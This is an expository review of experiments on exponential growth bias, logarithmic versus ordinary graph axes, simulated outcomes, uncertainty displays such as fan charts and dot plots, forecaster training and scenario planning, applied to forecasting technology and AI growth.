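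Doubling times helped less when students had to compare two growth rates. The median student who saw doubling times estimated the number of cases avoided at 8% of the true figure. Among those who answered this question first, 76% gave a number smaller than the difference between their own later estimates for fast and slow growth, so they made a mistake besides underestimating growth.

Most of the students evidently knew about exponential growth bias but couldn't tell which questions would produce it. Among students who estimated cases, 83% of those shown percentages and 91% of those shown doubling times thought other participants had guessed too low, but most of them had guessed too low themselves. Among those who estimated days, 66% thought most participants had overestimated the time, but most had not.

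### Why the reworded questions are easier

Students answering the original question have to calculate 974 × 1.26^30, which hardly anyone can do mentally. With a doubling time of three days, 30 days contain ten doublings, so the calculation becomes 974 × 2^10. Since 2^10 is 1,024, about 1,000 cases become about a million. The median answer of 256,000 is what 1,000 becomes after eight doublings, so the typical student may have used the right method but miscounted the doublings.

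A student estimating the number of days only has to count the doublings and multiply by the doubling time. Growing from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days at three days each and 80 days at eight days each. The benefit of the measures is also easy to calculate, because adding five days to each of the ten doublings delays reaching a million by 50 days.

This shortcut doesn't explain why students who saw only percentages also estimated days well. One reason may be that the same misunderstanding produces a smaller error in days than in cases. Someone who treats 26% growth as 20% would expect about 231,000 cases after 30 days instead of about a million, which is 77% too low. They would expect to reach a million cases after 38 days instead of 30, which is only 27% too long. Someone who assumed linear growth would get an answer of more than ten years and would probably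 notice that something was wrong.

Luck may also have helped with fast growth, where the correct answer was 30 days, because a month is a natural guess. For slow growth, the correct answer was 80 days. Students who saw percentages gave a median of 90 days, or about three months, while those who saw doubling times gave a median of 80, which looks more like a calculation than a guess.

People can easily estimate a doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. Growth of 9% a day, for example, gives about eight days. But Schonger and Sele did this calculation for their students, so the experiment doesn't show that people would think to do it themselves or remember to do it later.

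### A warning and smaller steps

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers and colleagues report three studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants estimated case counts for the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, conservatives more than liberals.

In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, when the number was in fact doubling every three days. Their estimates for the past week curved upward more than those of the other participants, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

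The warning combined a caution about the bias with the actual doubling time. The doubling time was probably the more useful part, because doubling times helped the Swiss students and knowing about the bias did not. The warning may also have increased support for distancing simply by alarming people.

The third study avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. All participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead, but one group first estimated it for four earlier dates, three days apart. This group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of the other participants. The group also supported distancing and a lockdown more, and its higher estimates statistically accounted for the difference in support.

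The steps probably worked because each required only one doubling. Five doublings multiply the number of cases by 32, but people who know the doubling time may not think to count doublings. Lammers and colleagues did not test whether participants would use the method on another problem without being told to.

### What a logarithmic axis does to forecasts

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so people should find it easier to extend there. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 122 volunteers in April 2020. The volunteers learned how logarithmic axes work, then saw graphs of the first 20 days of invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30.

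Hutzler and colleagues graphed five epidemics with average growth rates from 31% to 38% a day. They drew each one with ordinary and logarithmic axes, ending the axis either at 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as a newspaper might to include a country with a larger outbreak. On an ordinary axis that runs to 10,000, early growth is compressed at the bottom of the graph.

For the slowest epidemic, estimates were about right with a logarithmic axis (31%) and less accurate with an ordinary axis (34%). For the three faster epidemics, the logarithmic axis was clearly better than an ordinary axis that ran to 10,000, but not clearly better than one whose range suited the data.

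The accuracy at 31% may be partly a coincidence. Hutzler and colleagues imitated the real pandemic by making the growth rates fall throughout, so the lines grew less steep even on a logarithmic axis. A volunteer who extended the latest slope in a straight line would have guessed too high. Accurate estimates could have come from people who noticed the slowdown, or from people who habitually expect trends to flatten.

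Whether a logarithmic axis helps also depends on the task. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed 95 Lithuanian students graphs of made-up daily case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Students with a logarithmic axis often misread the graph, with between 42% and 54% answering each of the three reading questions correctly. But 96% of them correctly predicted which of the other two countries the Czech outbreak would resemble, compared with 60% of students with an ordinary axis.

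A common mistake was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis as 500. The correct value is the square root of 100 × 1,000, or about 316. Computer science students made this mistake more often than language students did, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Misread graphs and unchanged opinions

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found that a logarithmic axis made people worse at both reading a graph and forecasting from it (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*). They showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, with either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis, and asked in which of two recent weeks deaths had increased more. Their summary for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*,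 reports that 84% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 41% with the logarithmic one.

The gap was even wider for a similar question about an invented disease. The regression results imply that about 92% of people answered correctly with an ordinary axis and 10% with a logarithmic one. Since 10% is much worse than guessing, people were presumably picking the steeper part of the line. That is the right answer on an ordinary axis, where the steeper part shows the larger increase, but on a logarithmic axis it shows the faster percentage growth.

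Participants also forecast total deaths one week ahead. The average forecast was 63,429 with an ordinary axis and 71,250 with a logarithmic one, and the actual number was 54,256. A reader of the summary objected that a short forecast favours an ordinary axis, and that people might do better with a logarithmic one over four weeks. The reader added that the logarithmic graph had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, which included the answer. Romano and colleagues agreed that different questions or a different graph might have changed the result.

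These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because people in all three tended to give higher forecasts with a logarithmic axis. This improved the forecasts in Hutzler's experiment, where the epidemics grew so fast that people guessed too low with an ordinary axis. It made them worse in Romano's experiment, where American deaths rose by only 39% in the week being forecast and people already guessed too high with an ordinary axis. Melnik-Leroy's students guessed too low with an ordinary axis and too high with a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis therefore doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate.

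It is less clear whether the axis affects people's opinions. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that people who saw logarithmic graphs made less accurate predictions, considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them.

In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020), Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues found no such effect among 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. Support for staying at home was the same whether people saw an ordinary graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph at all. But 54% gave the highest possible level of support, which left little room for a graph to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen many such graphs. They didn't ask for forecasts,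 so their result doesn't show whether people understood the graphs.

Romano and colleagues report that the axis changed policy views, but their evidence is weak. For example, people who saw an ordinary axis wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer than those who saw a logarithmic one, but only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph. The axis had strongly affected that understanding, and adjusting for something the experiment has changed can create misleading differences. Without the adjustment, the difference between the two randomly assigned groups was about two days and could easily be due to chance. The unadjusted differences in support for closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax to fund masks could also easily be due to chance.

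### Can people learn to do better?

According to Banerjee and colleagues, Levy and Tasoff concluded in 2017 that simple nudges such as a graph are unlikely to eliminate the bias.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues had more success with a two-slide lesson. Students shown a logarithmic axis learned that each labelled value was ten times the one before. Students shown an ordinary axis learned that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. Both groups then answered the same questions again.

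Among students shown a logarithmic axis, the share who answered the halfway-point question correctly rose from 35% to 89% in computer science, but only from 50% to 58% in languages. With an ordinary axis, the share who correctly predicted which country the Czech outbreak would resemble rose from 61% to 93%. The computer science students' average forecast of Czech cases rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406.

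These gains may not all come from learning. The second set of graphs had extra labels and gridlines, and the students had just been invited to reconsider their answers. The lesson on timing also nearly gave away the answer about the Czech outbreak. To separate these effects, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues would have needed a group that saw the new graphs without a lesson, and a test with different data.

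Better evidence on teaching comes from a pension scheme in rural China, where people could pay in between 100 and 500 yuan a year. *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (Song, 2020) describes a 2011 experiment with 1,104 households. Interviewers explained the scheme to every household. They told some households what pension someone who started at 30 would get from each level of contribution. They gave others the same figures and a short lesson on compound interest. For example, they asked what 100 yuan would be worth after 30 years at 9%, gave the answer (1,327 yuan), and explained that interest also earns interest.

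Households that heard only about the scheme contributed 133 yuan on average. Those that also saw the figures contributed 156 yuan, and those that saw the figures and had the lesson contributed 182. The lesson seems to have helped people apply the figures to their own situation. It added little for people around 30, whom the example fitted. For those aged 45 to 55, the figures alone raised contributions by about 8 yuan, while the figures and the lesson together raised them by about 50.

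But few people could solve a new problem after the lesson. Later in the same visit, the interviewers asked what 100 yuan would be worth after 30 years at 6% interest. Only 7.0% of the households that had the lesson chose the right answer, compared with 6.3% of those that saw only the figures and 3.5% of the rest. Song found that wrong answers were also somewhat less extreme after the lesson, and concludes that the lesson partly corrected the misunderstanding. Even a household that still can't calculate the interest could save more because the lesson made the promised pension more believable.

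The effect on saving lasted. In 2018, households that had the lesson were still contributing 45 yuan more than those that had heard only about the scheme. However, only 9% of participants had changed their contribution since the experiment, so Song thinks the difference probably persisted through inertia, and it isn't evidence that anyone remembered how compound interest works.

Goda, Manchester and Sojourner ran a trial with nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees. Giving employees projections of how much retirement income extra contributions would produce, along with general planning advice, led them to save more. But as Goda notes in *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?*, people tend to overestimate the retirement income their current saving will produce, so the projections probably didn't work by correcting an underestimate of growth. Some employees may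 have saved more because they learned that they would have less than they expected.

The remedies also faced very different tests:

| Remedy | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Doubling times, or asking for days (Schonger and Sele) | Same task, with the help built into the question |
| Warning with a doubling time (Lammers and colleagues) | Same task, immediately afterwards |
| Intermediate estimates (Lammers and colleagues) | Same task, with the steps built in |
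| Logarithmic axis (Hutzler and colleagues; Romano and colleagues) | Same task, with the graph in view |
| Two-slide lesson (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | Same questions and data, immediately afterwards |
| Lesson on compound interest (Song) | New question at the same visit; real contributions that year and seven years later |
| Savings projections (Goda and colleagues) | New task: real saving decisions |

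Only Song tested people on a new growth problem, and nobody tested them on one later. The evidence that a good presentation helps people while they are looking at it is much stronger than the evidence that they learn to judge growth without it.

### What could help with technology?

In most of these experiments, participants either knew the growth rate or could see it in a smooth curve. Technology forecasters have to estimate it, so they can still make a rate error. The people who counted doublings in March 2020 were using a rate that did not last. Between 18 and 25 April, American deaths grew at a pace that would double them in about 15 days, not three. At the three-day rate, they would have grown about fivefold that week.

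Asking how long growth will take could still help, because uncertainty about the growth rate has a much smaller effect on the answer. Take the earlier example of a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in the first 10 months:

| | S-curve, ceiling 100 | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity after 60 months | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| Months to reach 64 | 75 | 60 | 47 |
| Months to reach 128 | Never | 70 | 52 |

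After 60 months, the highest quantity is more than ten times the lowest (415 versus 39), but the longest time to reach 64 is only 1.6 times the shortest (75 months versus 47). People can probably think more sensibly about the narrower range. A target of 128 also makes the forecaster consider whether growth might stop first.

The same applies if growth is exponential but the doubling time could be between 8 and 12 months. The range of possible quantities widens every year, but the longest time needed to reach any given level is always 1.5 times the shortest, because the number of doublings is the same. For AI, someone could ask when systems will be able to complete month-long tasks, instead of how long a task they will manage in 2030.

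But forecasts in months can make large differences look small. Someone planning power stations needs to know how much electricity people will use in a given year, so they have to convert the forecast back into a quantity. They could do this one doubling at a time, and repeat it for a short, a medium and a long doubling time. This combines two methods that worked in the experiments, but none of the experiments tried it with an uncertain growth rate.

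Logarithmic axes are useful for comparing a young technology with a mature one, whose much larger numbers would make the young one's growth look flat on an ordinary axis. They also show a lasting change in the growth rate as a bend. But if they raise forecasts, they could make people too confident that a trend will continue. For a technology that is about to level off, people's usual tendency to underestimate exponential growth would give a better forecast.

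Showing an ordinary graph beside a logarithmic one might let people read the numbers from the first and judge the growth rate from the second. Romano and colleagues recommend using an ordinary axis, or at least showing both. They considered testing the two graphs together but chose larger groups instead, partly because they expected people to look only at the ordinary one.

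## Do simulations and graphs of uncertainty improve calibration?

Good graphs and simulations help people read the uncertainty in a forecast, and some help people make better decisions while using them. But there is little evidence that people who have used them are better calibrated when they later make new forecasts without them. There is better evidence that short lessons in probability improve calibration on later forecasts.

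These results are easy to confuse. Suppose a graph shows a 90% chance that a quantity will be between 32 and 181 in five years. Someone reads it correctly if they understand that the quantity has a 10% chance of falling outside that range. They use it well if it helps them make a sensible decision, such as how large a warehouse to build. Their calibration has improved only if they later give more reliable ranges for other quantities without the graph.

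### Watching outcomes instead of reading a summary

Simulated experience means learning about chances by watching many simulated outcomes instead of reading a summary of them. The Monty Hall problem shows why this can help. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it wins two times in three. Someone who plays 60 simulated games and always switches will win about 40, and can see that switching helps without knowing probability theory.

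In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) had people with different amounts of statistical training answer seven well-known probability problems with and without a simulator. In another experiment, people interpreted a statistical analysis to make inferences for investment decisions. Even those who knew no statistics gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes, and many preferred to get the information that way.

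People are good at noticing how often things happen, and a simulator lets them count instead of calculate. But counting also gives them the answer, so someone who watches 60 simulated Monty Hall games and correctly reports that switching won 40 hasn't shown that they could solve a different problem without a simulator.

Ordinary statistical summaries can mislead even people who use them for a living. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, surveyed 257 academic economists about a regression, which is a line fitted to scattered data. In one version, the outcome Y rose by about 1 for each unit of X, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.936 to 1.067. The economists had to give the chance that a person with an X of 1 would get a Y above 0.936. The correct answer is 51%, because individual outcomes vary so widely around the line that almost half would fall below 0.936.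 But 60% of the economists who saw a standard table of results said more than 80%, because they treated a precise estimate of the average effect as a precise prediction for one person.

Adding a scatterplot and a number for the size of the scatter helped only somewhat, and about half the economists still ignored the scatter. Those who saw only the scatterplot were much more accurate and took less time, although many complained that they couldn't answer without the numbers. Economists who often used regression did no better than the rest. Only 9% of the economists invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

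The same mistake is easy to make with a technology trend, because the fitted growth rate can be precise even when individual years are far from the trend line. Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Communicating forecasts*, recommend that forecasters give decision makers both a forecast and a simulation they can try out.

### Simulated investments

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, tested whether simulations change how people invest. Participants divided money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. They learned about the risky fund from a numerical description, by sampling returns one at a time, from a graph of the possible returns, or from a "risk tool" that combined these. The tool added each simulated return to a graph until it showed the whole distribution. Across five experiments with a total of 936 participants, people who used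 the tool tended to see less risk, feel better informed and put more money into the risky fund.

On average, those participants sampled only about 14 returns before the computer took over, too few to give a reliable picture of rare losses. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, avoided this problem by making each participant draw 130 returns by hand. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich read a description of a share index and chose one of five products, ranging from a guaranteed return to the index itself. They then drew 30 returns from the index and 20 from each product, and chose again.

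After the simulation, 35% of the students chose a riskier product and 16% a safer one. When other students used the simulation first and read the description afterwards, their second choices did not show this shift towards risk. So the shift probably came from the simulation rather than just from considering the decision twice.

Bradbury and colleagues also asked students to estimate the chances of various returns over a year, before the simulation and again after the 30 draws from the index. Comparing the two sets of estimates tests whether students judged risk better, which is separate from whether they took more of it.

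| Return over a year | True chance | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 26% | 10% | 15% |

Most of these estimates improved, but the students still badly underestimated the chance of a good year. The median estimate for a very large loss moved away from the truth, although the average student's error on that question fell. The questions were about an index the students had just watched, so the experiment shows that they read the simulation fairly well, but it doesn't show that they would judge another investment better.

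*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) found no benefit in four online studies with a much larger sample, 3,804 people in Britain, using versions of Kaufmann's four methods. In the first study, people who used the risk tool put an average of 53% of their money into the risky stock, compared with 51% for those who read a description and 52% for a control group that had no help. The tool also didn't make people feel better informed or more confident. Clearer instructions and higher pay made no difference in later studies.

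People who used the tool also misjudged the stock's risk. On average, they estimated a 39% chance of losing money over five years, almost the same as the 38% estimated by people who had only read the description. The stock returned an average of 2.16% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 7.42%. If quarterly returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of a loss over five years is about 12%.

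Differences in method might explain the two studies' results. Bradbury and colleagues required far more sampling and paid students for accurate probability estimates, while Lejarraga and colleagues paid people according to how their investments performed. People in the British studies also made 20 decisions in a row and saw the result of each, but this feedback can't fully explain the results because the groups already made similar choices in the first round after using the tools. The British studies are strong evidence that a short session with a simulator does not reliably change how people invest. A longer session might help people estimate probabilities.

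Lejarraga and colleagues also tested a stock with a 2% chance of losing about 70% of its value in any period, which made it a worse investment than the safe deposit. About two-thirds of people would never see such a crash in 20 periods (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Among people who had already invested for 20 periods, those who then read a description put 40% of their money into the stock, compared with 48% to 54% for those who used the other tools. People seem to have understood the danger better from the description, which gave the stock's lower average return and larger standard deviation, than from simulated outcomes.

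### Fan charts, dot plots and animated outcomes

A fan chart, one of several ways to show a range of outcomes, draws the central forecast as a line inside shaded bands that widen over time. For the earlier example with a doubling time of 8 to 12 months, the 90% band would run from about 6 to 13 at month 30 and from 32 to 181 at month 60. The Bank of England has published fan charts of inflation since the 1990s.

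A quantile dot plot divides the same forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws each one as a dot. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. If the doubling time follows a bell curve, four of the 20 dots for month 60 are above 100, so a reader can count them to find that the chance of passing 100 is about 20%. On a fan chart, the reader would have to estimate that chance from the shading.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each short frame shows one possible outcome. It is most useful for comparing uncertain quantities. Suppose one company's sales will be about 50 and another's about 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% ranges, 34 to 66 and 44 to 76, overlap so much that few people could work out the second company's chance of selling more. The true chance is 76%, so the second company is ahead in about three out of four frames.

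Hullman, Resnick and Adar tested such animations in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015). Error bars show a range as a line, and violin plots show the whole distribution as a shape that is widest where outcomes are most likely. People compared two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, all three displays worked about equally well. Animations take time to watch, though, and a short look gives only a rough answer. Someone who counts 20 frames in the sales example will typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

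Kay, Kola and colleagues developed quantile dot plots for bus arrival times in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016). People read probabilities slightly more consistently from dot plots than from smooth curves, with estimates that varied less by a factor of about 1.15. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) also tested decisions. Participants earned money by choosing when to leave for a bus. With a plot of 50 dots, their choices earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those of people who saw only a single predicted time.

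However, the graphs that produce the least biased estimates don't always lead to the best decisions, as Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) found when they compared eight designs in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. Designers who want to improve decisions therefore need to test their graphs' effect on decisions directly.

The number of outcomes people consider may matter too. In *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, participants estimated where balls would land in a machine that scattered them, and some pictured the outcome first. In a version that spread the balls widely, participants who had not pictured the outcome were well calibrated, while those who had were too sure that the balls would land near the middle. They imagined the outcome rather than watching a computer simulate it, but the result suggests that a vivid picture of an outcome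 can make people overconfident.

### How hurricane maps mislead

People can misread even a familiar picture of uncertainty, such as the cone on the US National Hurricane Center's traditional forecast map. The cone starts at the storm and widens in the direction of travel, showing where the storm's centre will probably go. Forecasters set its width so that about two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years would fall inside it. The centre therefore leaves the cone fairly often, and wind and flooding can reach well beyond the cone even when the centre stays inside.

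*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how people misunderstood hurricane forecast maps. Some took the cone's edge as the limit of the danger, and some paid too much attention to the line down the middle. In experiments, people have also mistaken the widening cone for a growing storm.

Drawing many simulated tracks instead of a cone avoids the impression that the storm is growing, but it can mislead people about the danger at a single place. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) compared the two displays in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. The tracks gave people a better sense of how the likely paths were distributed. However, people could give too much weight to a track that happened to pass through the place they were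 judging, even though another simulation might have put it somewhere else.

Forecasts of technology can mislead in similar ways. A reader may take the upper edge of a fan chart's 90% band as the highest level AI could reach, even though the forecast leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a higher outcome. If the chart shows separate growth curves instead, readers may give the steepest one more attention than its probability justifies.

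### Do people do better on new questions?

To find out whether simulations teach people anything general, researchers have to remove the simulation and ask people a different question. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) did this in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* with 100 people who had studied life or social sciences. They wanted to correct people's tendency to overestimate how reliable small samples are. The average height of 10 men, for example, varies much more from sample to sample than the average of 60 men.

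Participants watched two groups of dots grow from 10 to as many as 320 dots each. They had to decide whether the groups came from the same population or from populations with slightly different averages. They could answer at any time or wait for more dots, and they earned money for correct answers. They improved over 80 rounds, and 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples.

But participants, even those who had improved most at the task, did no better on a quiz about sample sizes after the training than on a similar one before it. They had plenty of room to improve, since 20% had scored zero on the six relevant questions. Bishop and colleagues suggest that simulations may need to come with an explicit explanation of the principle. People may have learned that waiting helps in a game with dots without seeing that the same rule applies to a written question about a survey.

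People may learn more from a graph if they predict the data before seeing it. In *Explaining the Gap* (2017), Kim, Reinecke and Hullman asked people to predict data and then showed them how far their predictions were from the actual figures. People who made predictions and explained the data to themselves later remembered and understood it better than people who simply saw it. This could suit growth curves well, because someone who continues a curve too flatly would see how far the real one rises above their line. However, the study tested how well people remembered and understood the data they had seen, not whether they made better forecasts of new data.

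The strongest evidence of improvement on new questions comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates and to update their forecasts when news arrived.

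Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over four years. A 10% improvement would reduce an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. An earlier analysis, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), found that training improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Working in teams also improved both.

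Forecasters also received scores as their questions resolved, and those who practised more tended to be more accurate. It is hard to say how much the practice itself helped, because people who enjoy forecasting or are good at it may choose to do more of it. The effect of the training is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random.

This test was much harder than those in the simulation experiments. The forecasters faced new questions for months after a short lesson, and nobody knew the answers at the time. But most of the questions were about politics and economics over the following months, and forecasting years of compounding growth was not the main difficulty. Learning to look at similar past cases would probably help someone forecast a technology, though it could also lead them to expect a slowdown if most of the cases they chose had slowed down.

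### When the simulation assumes the wrong growth

A simulation can only show outcomes that its assumptions allow. Hogarth and Soyer's method works when the simulated outcomes are plentiful and representative of the real ones. The Monty Hall problem meets this condition because its rules are known, but nobody knows the rules that will govern a technology over the next ten years. The data in the economists' survey also satisfied all the assumptions of the regression, and Soyer and Hogarth warn that real relationships may not hold outside the data used to estimate them.

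In the worked example, suppose each run of a simulation draws a doubling time from the bell curve used for the dot plot and keeps it constant. If each real doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the quantity will be 415 at month 60, far above the simulation's 90% range. Only about one run in 190 produces a value that high, so someone who watched 100 runs would more likely than not see none.

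Watching more runs would make this person more confident without improving the forecast. A dot plot or an animation would have the same fault, because it would accurately show the wrong range. The *AI 2027* team's surprise at how early AI sped up research was probably a failure of this kind.

One remedy is to vary the type of growth in the simulation as well as the rate. Half the runs might use a constant doubling time, a quarter an S-curve, and the rest shrinking doubling times. Viewers would then see some very high outcomes and some that level off. But these shares are guesses, and so is the rate at which the doubling times shrink.

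A smooth animation that hides the modeller's assumptions may do more harm than a plain table that lists them. Letting viewers change the assumptions and see how the results change would be more useful, although it might teach them more about the model than about the technology.

None of the simulation and graph experiments described here used exponential growth or AI forecasts and then measured people's calibration on new forecasts. A simulator might help people see what a doubling time of four months implies, since many get the compounding wrong. But it might not make them suitably unsure that the doubling time will stay at four months, and a simulator that keeps the doubling time fixed could easily make them more confident that it will.

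## Do scenario exercises improve or distort later forecasts?

Scenario exercises often change people's judgements, but there is little evidence that they make later forecasts better calibrated. Considering several futures can widen a forecast range that is too narrow, but it can also make each one seem too likely. The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which a short course on scenarios slightly improved people's forecasts. The course also taught them to avoid mistakes that scenarios tend to cause.

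### The case for considering several futures

J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker described an American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales before it planned a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. If the staff had first worked through a scenario in which the product was a great success, they might have set the upper limit higher.

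Telling people to widen their ranges isn't enough to make them well calibrated. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) cites a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, in which people gave ranges that should have contained the answer half the time. Twice as many answers fell outside the ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa thought general advice to widen the ranges was inadequate because the error varied so much between questions and between people. People who know about the problem may also have widened their ranges already. Scenarios could do better if they give people specific reasons to widen a particular range.

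Experiments with students have had mixed results on how scenarios affect the ranges people give in forecasts. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast business issues they chose themselves, such as a company's market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. The study had no control group, so some of them might have given wider ranges the second time anyway.

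Ranges can also shrink. *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Schoemaker found this may happen when people have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they don't believe the reasons they come up with. A person who can think of only a far-fetched way for sales to triple may conclude that sales won't triple.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who hadn't. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the two experiments' results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a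 control group, or because the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting. Confidence alone doesn't show whether forecasts are well calibrated, and nobody can check the longest of Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts until the 2040s.

In a third experiment with students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone presents the same facts in another way. The students also rated their own decisions as better. Neither result shows that they could forecast better.

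### Experts judging thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested whether scenarios affect experts making real decisions. They ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company executives, government planners and other people who knew the region.

A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it with their group. They then judged how useful each investment would be in that future and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon they heard from the groups that had studied the other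 scenarios and answered the original questions a third time.

Many individual judgements changed, but overall confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements after considering all the scenarios, yet the number in the "highly certain" category went from 158 to 157. At a port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

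There was no control group here either, and people who answer the same questions twice in a week often give slightly different answers, so it isn't clear how many answers would have changed without the workshop. The random assignment gives better evidence about the effect of a single scenario. When port experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it.

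A single detailed scenario can pull experts towards decisions that suit that future, even when they were assigned it at random. The experts who were most confident beforehand changed their minds least. At both workshops, about 36% of their judgements changed after one scenario, compared with roughly 70% or more of other experts' judgements. This is discouraging if overconfident people most need to reconsider.

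In a third workshop, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and keeping more flexibility, for example by setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. This may be a sensible change for people who can't tell what will happen, but it doesn't require their probability estimates to become more accurate.

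All these results come from one day of scenario work, whereas companies such as Shell use scenarios continually. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) argues that companies need to make scenario planning a lasting capability and link it to their other processes. The workshops can't show whether doing so would affect judgement differently.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

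The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 American presidential election considered that candidate more likely to win, even though imagining the result gave them no new information about the voters. Carroll proposed that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily.

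Scenario exercises ask people to imagine several futures in detail, which could make all of those futures seem more likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for long studies of political experts' forecasts, tested this by having experts work through possible futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Econlib (2006) reports that afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

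Detailed stories can push an expert's probabilities above 100% in total. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. The exercise then describes three possible break-ups: Quebec leaves alone, the eastern provinces stay with Ontario, or Alberta moves closer to the United States. Each story sounds plausible, so the expert gives each one 15%. That raises the chance of a break-up to 45%, but the expert may not think to lower the 80% for staying together, which leaves a total of 125%.

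Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Foxes, in Tetlock's terms, are open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their knowledge probably helped them fill in the stories, and their open-mindedness made them take the stories seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and avoided the error.

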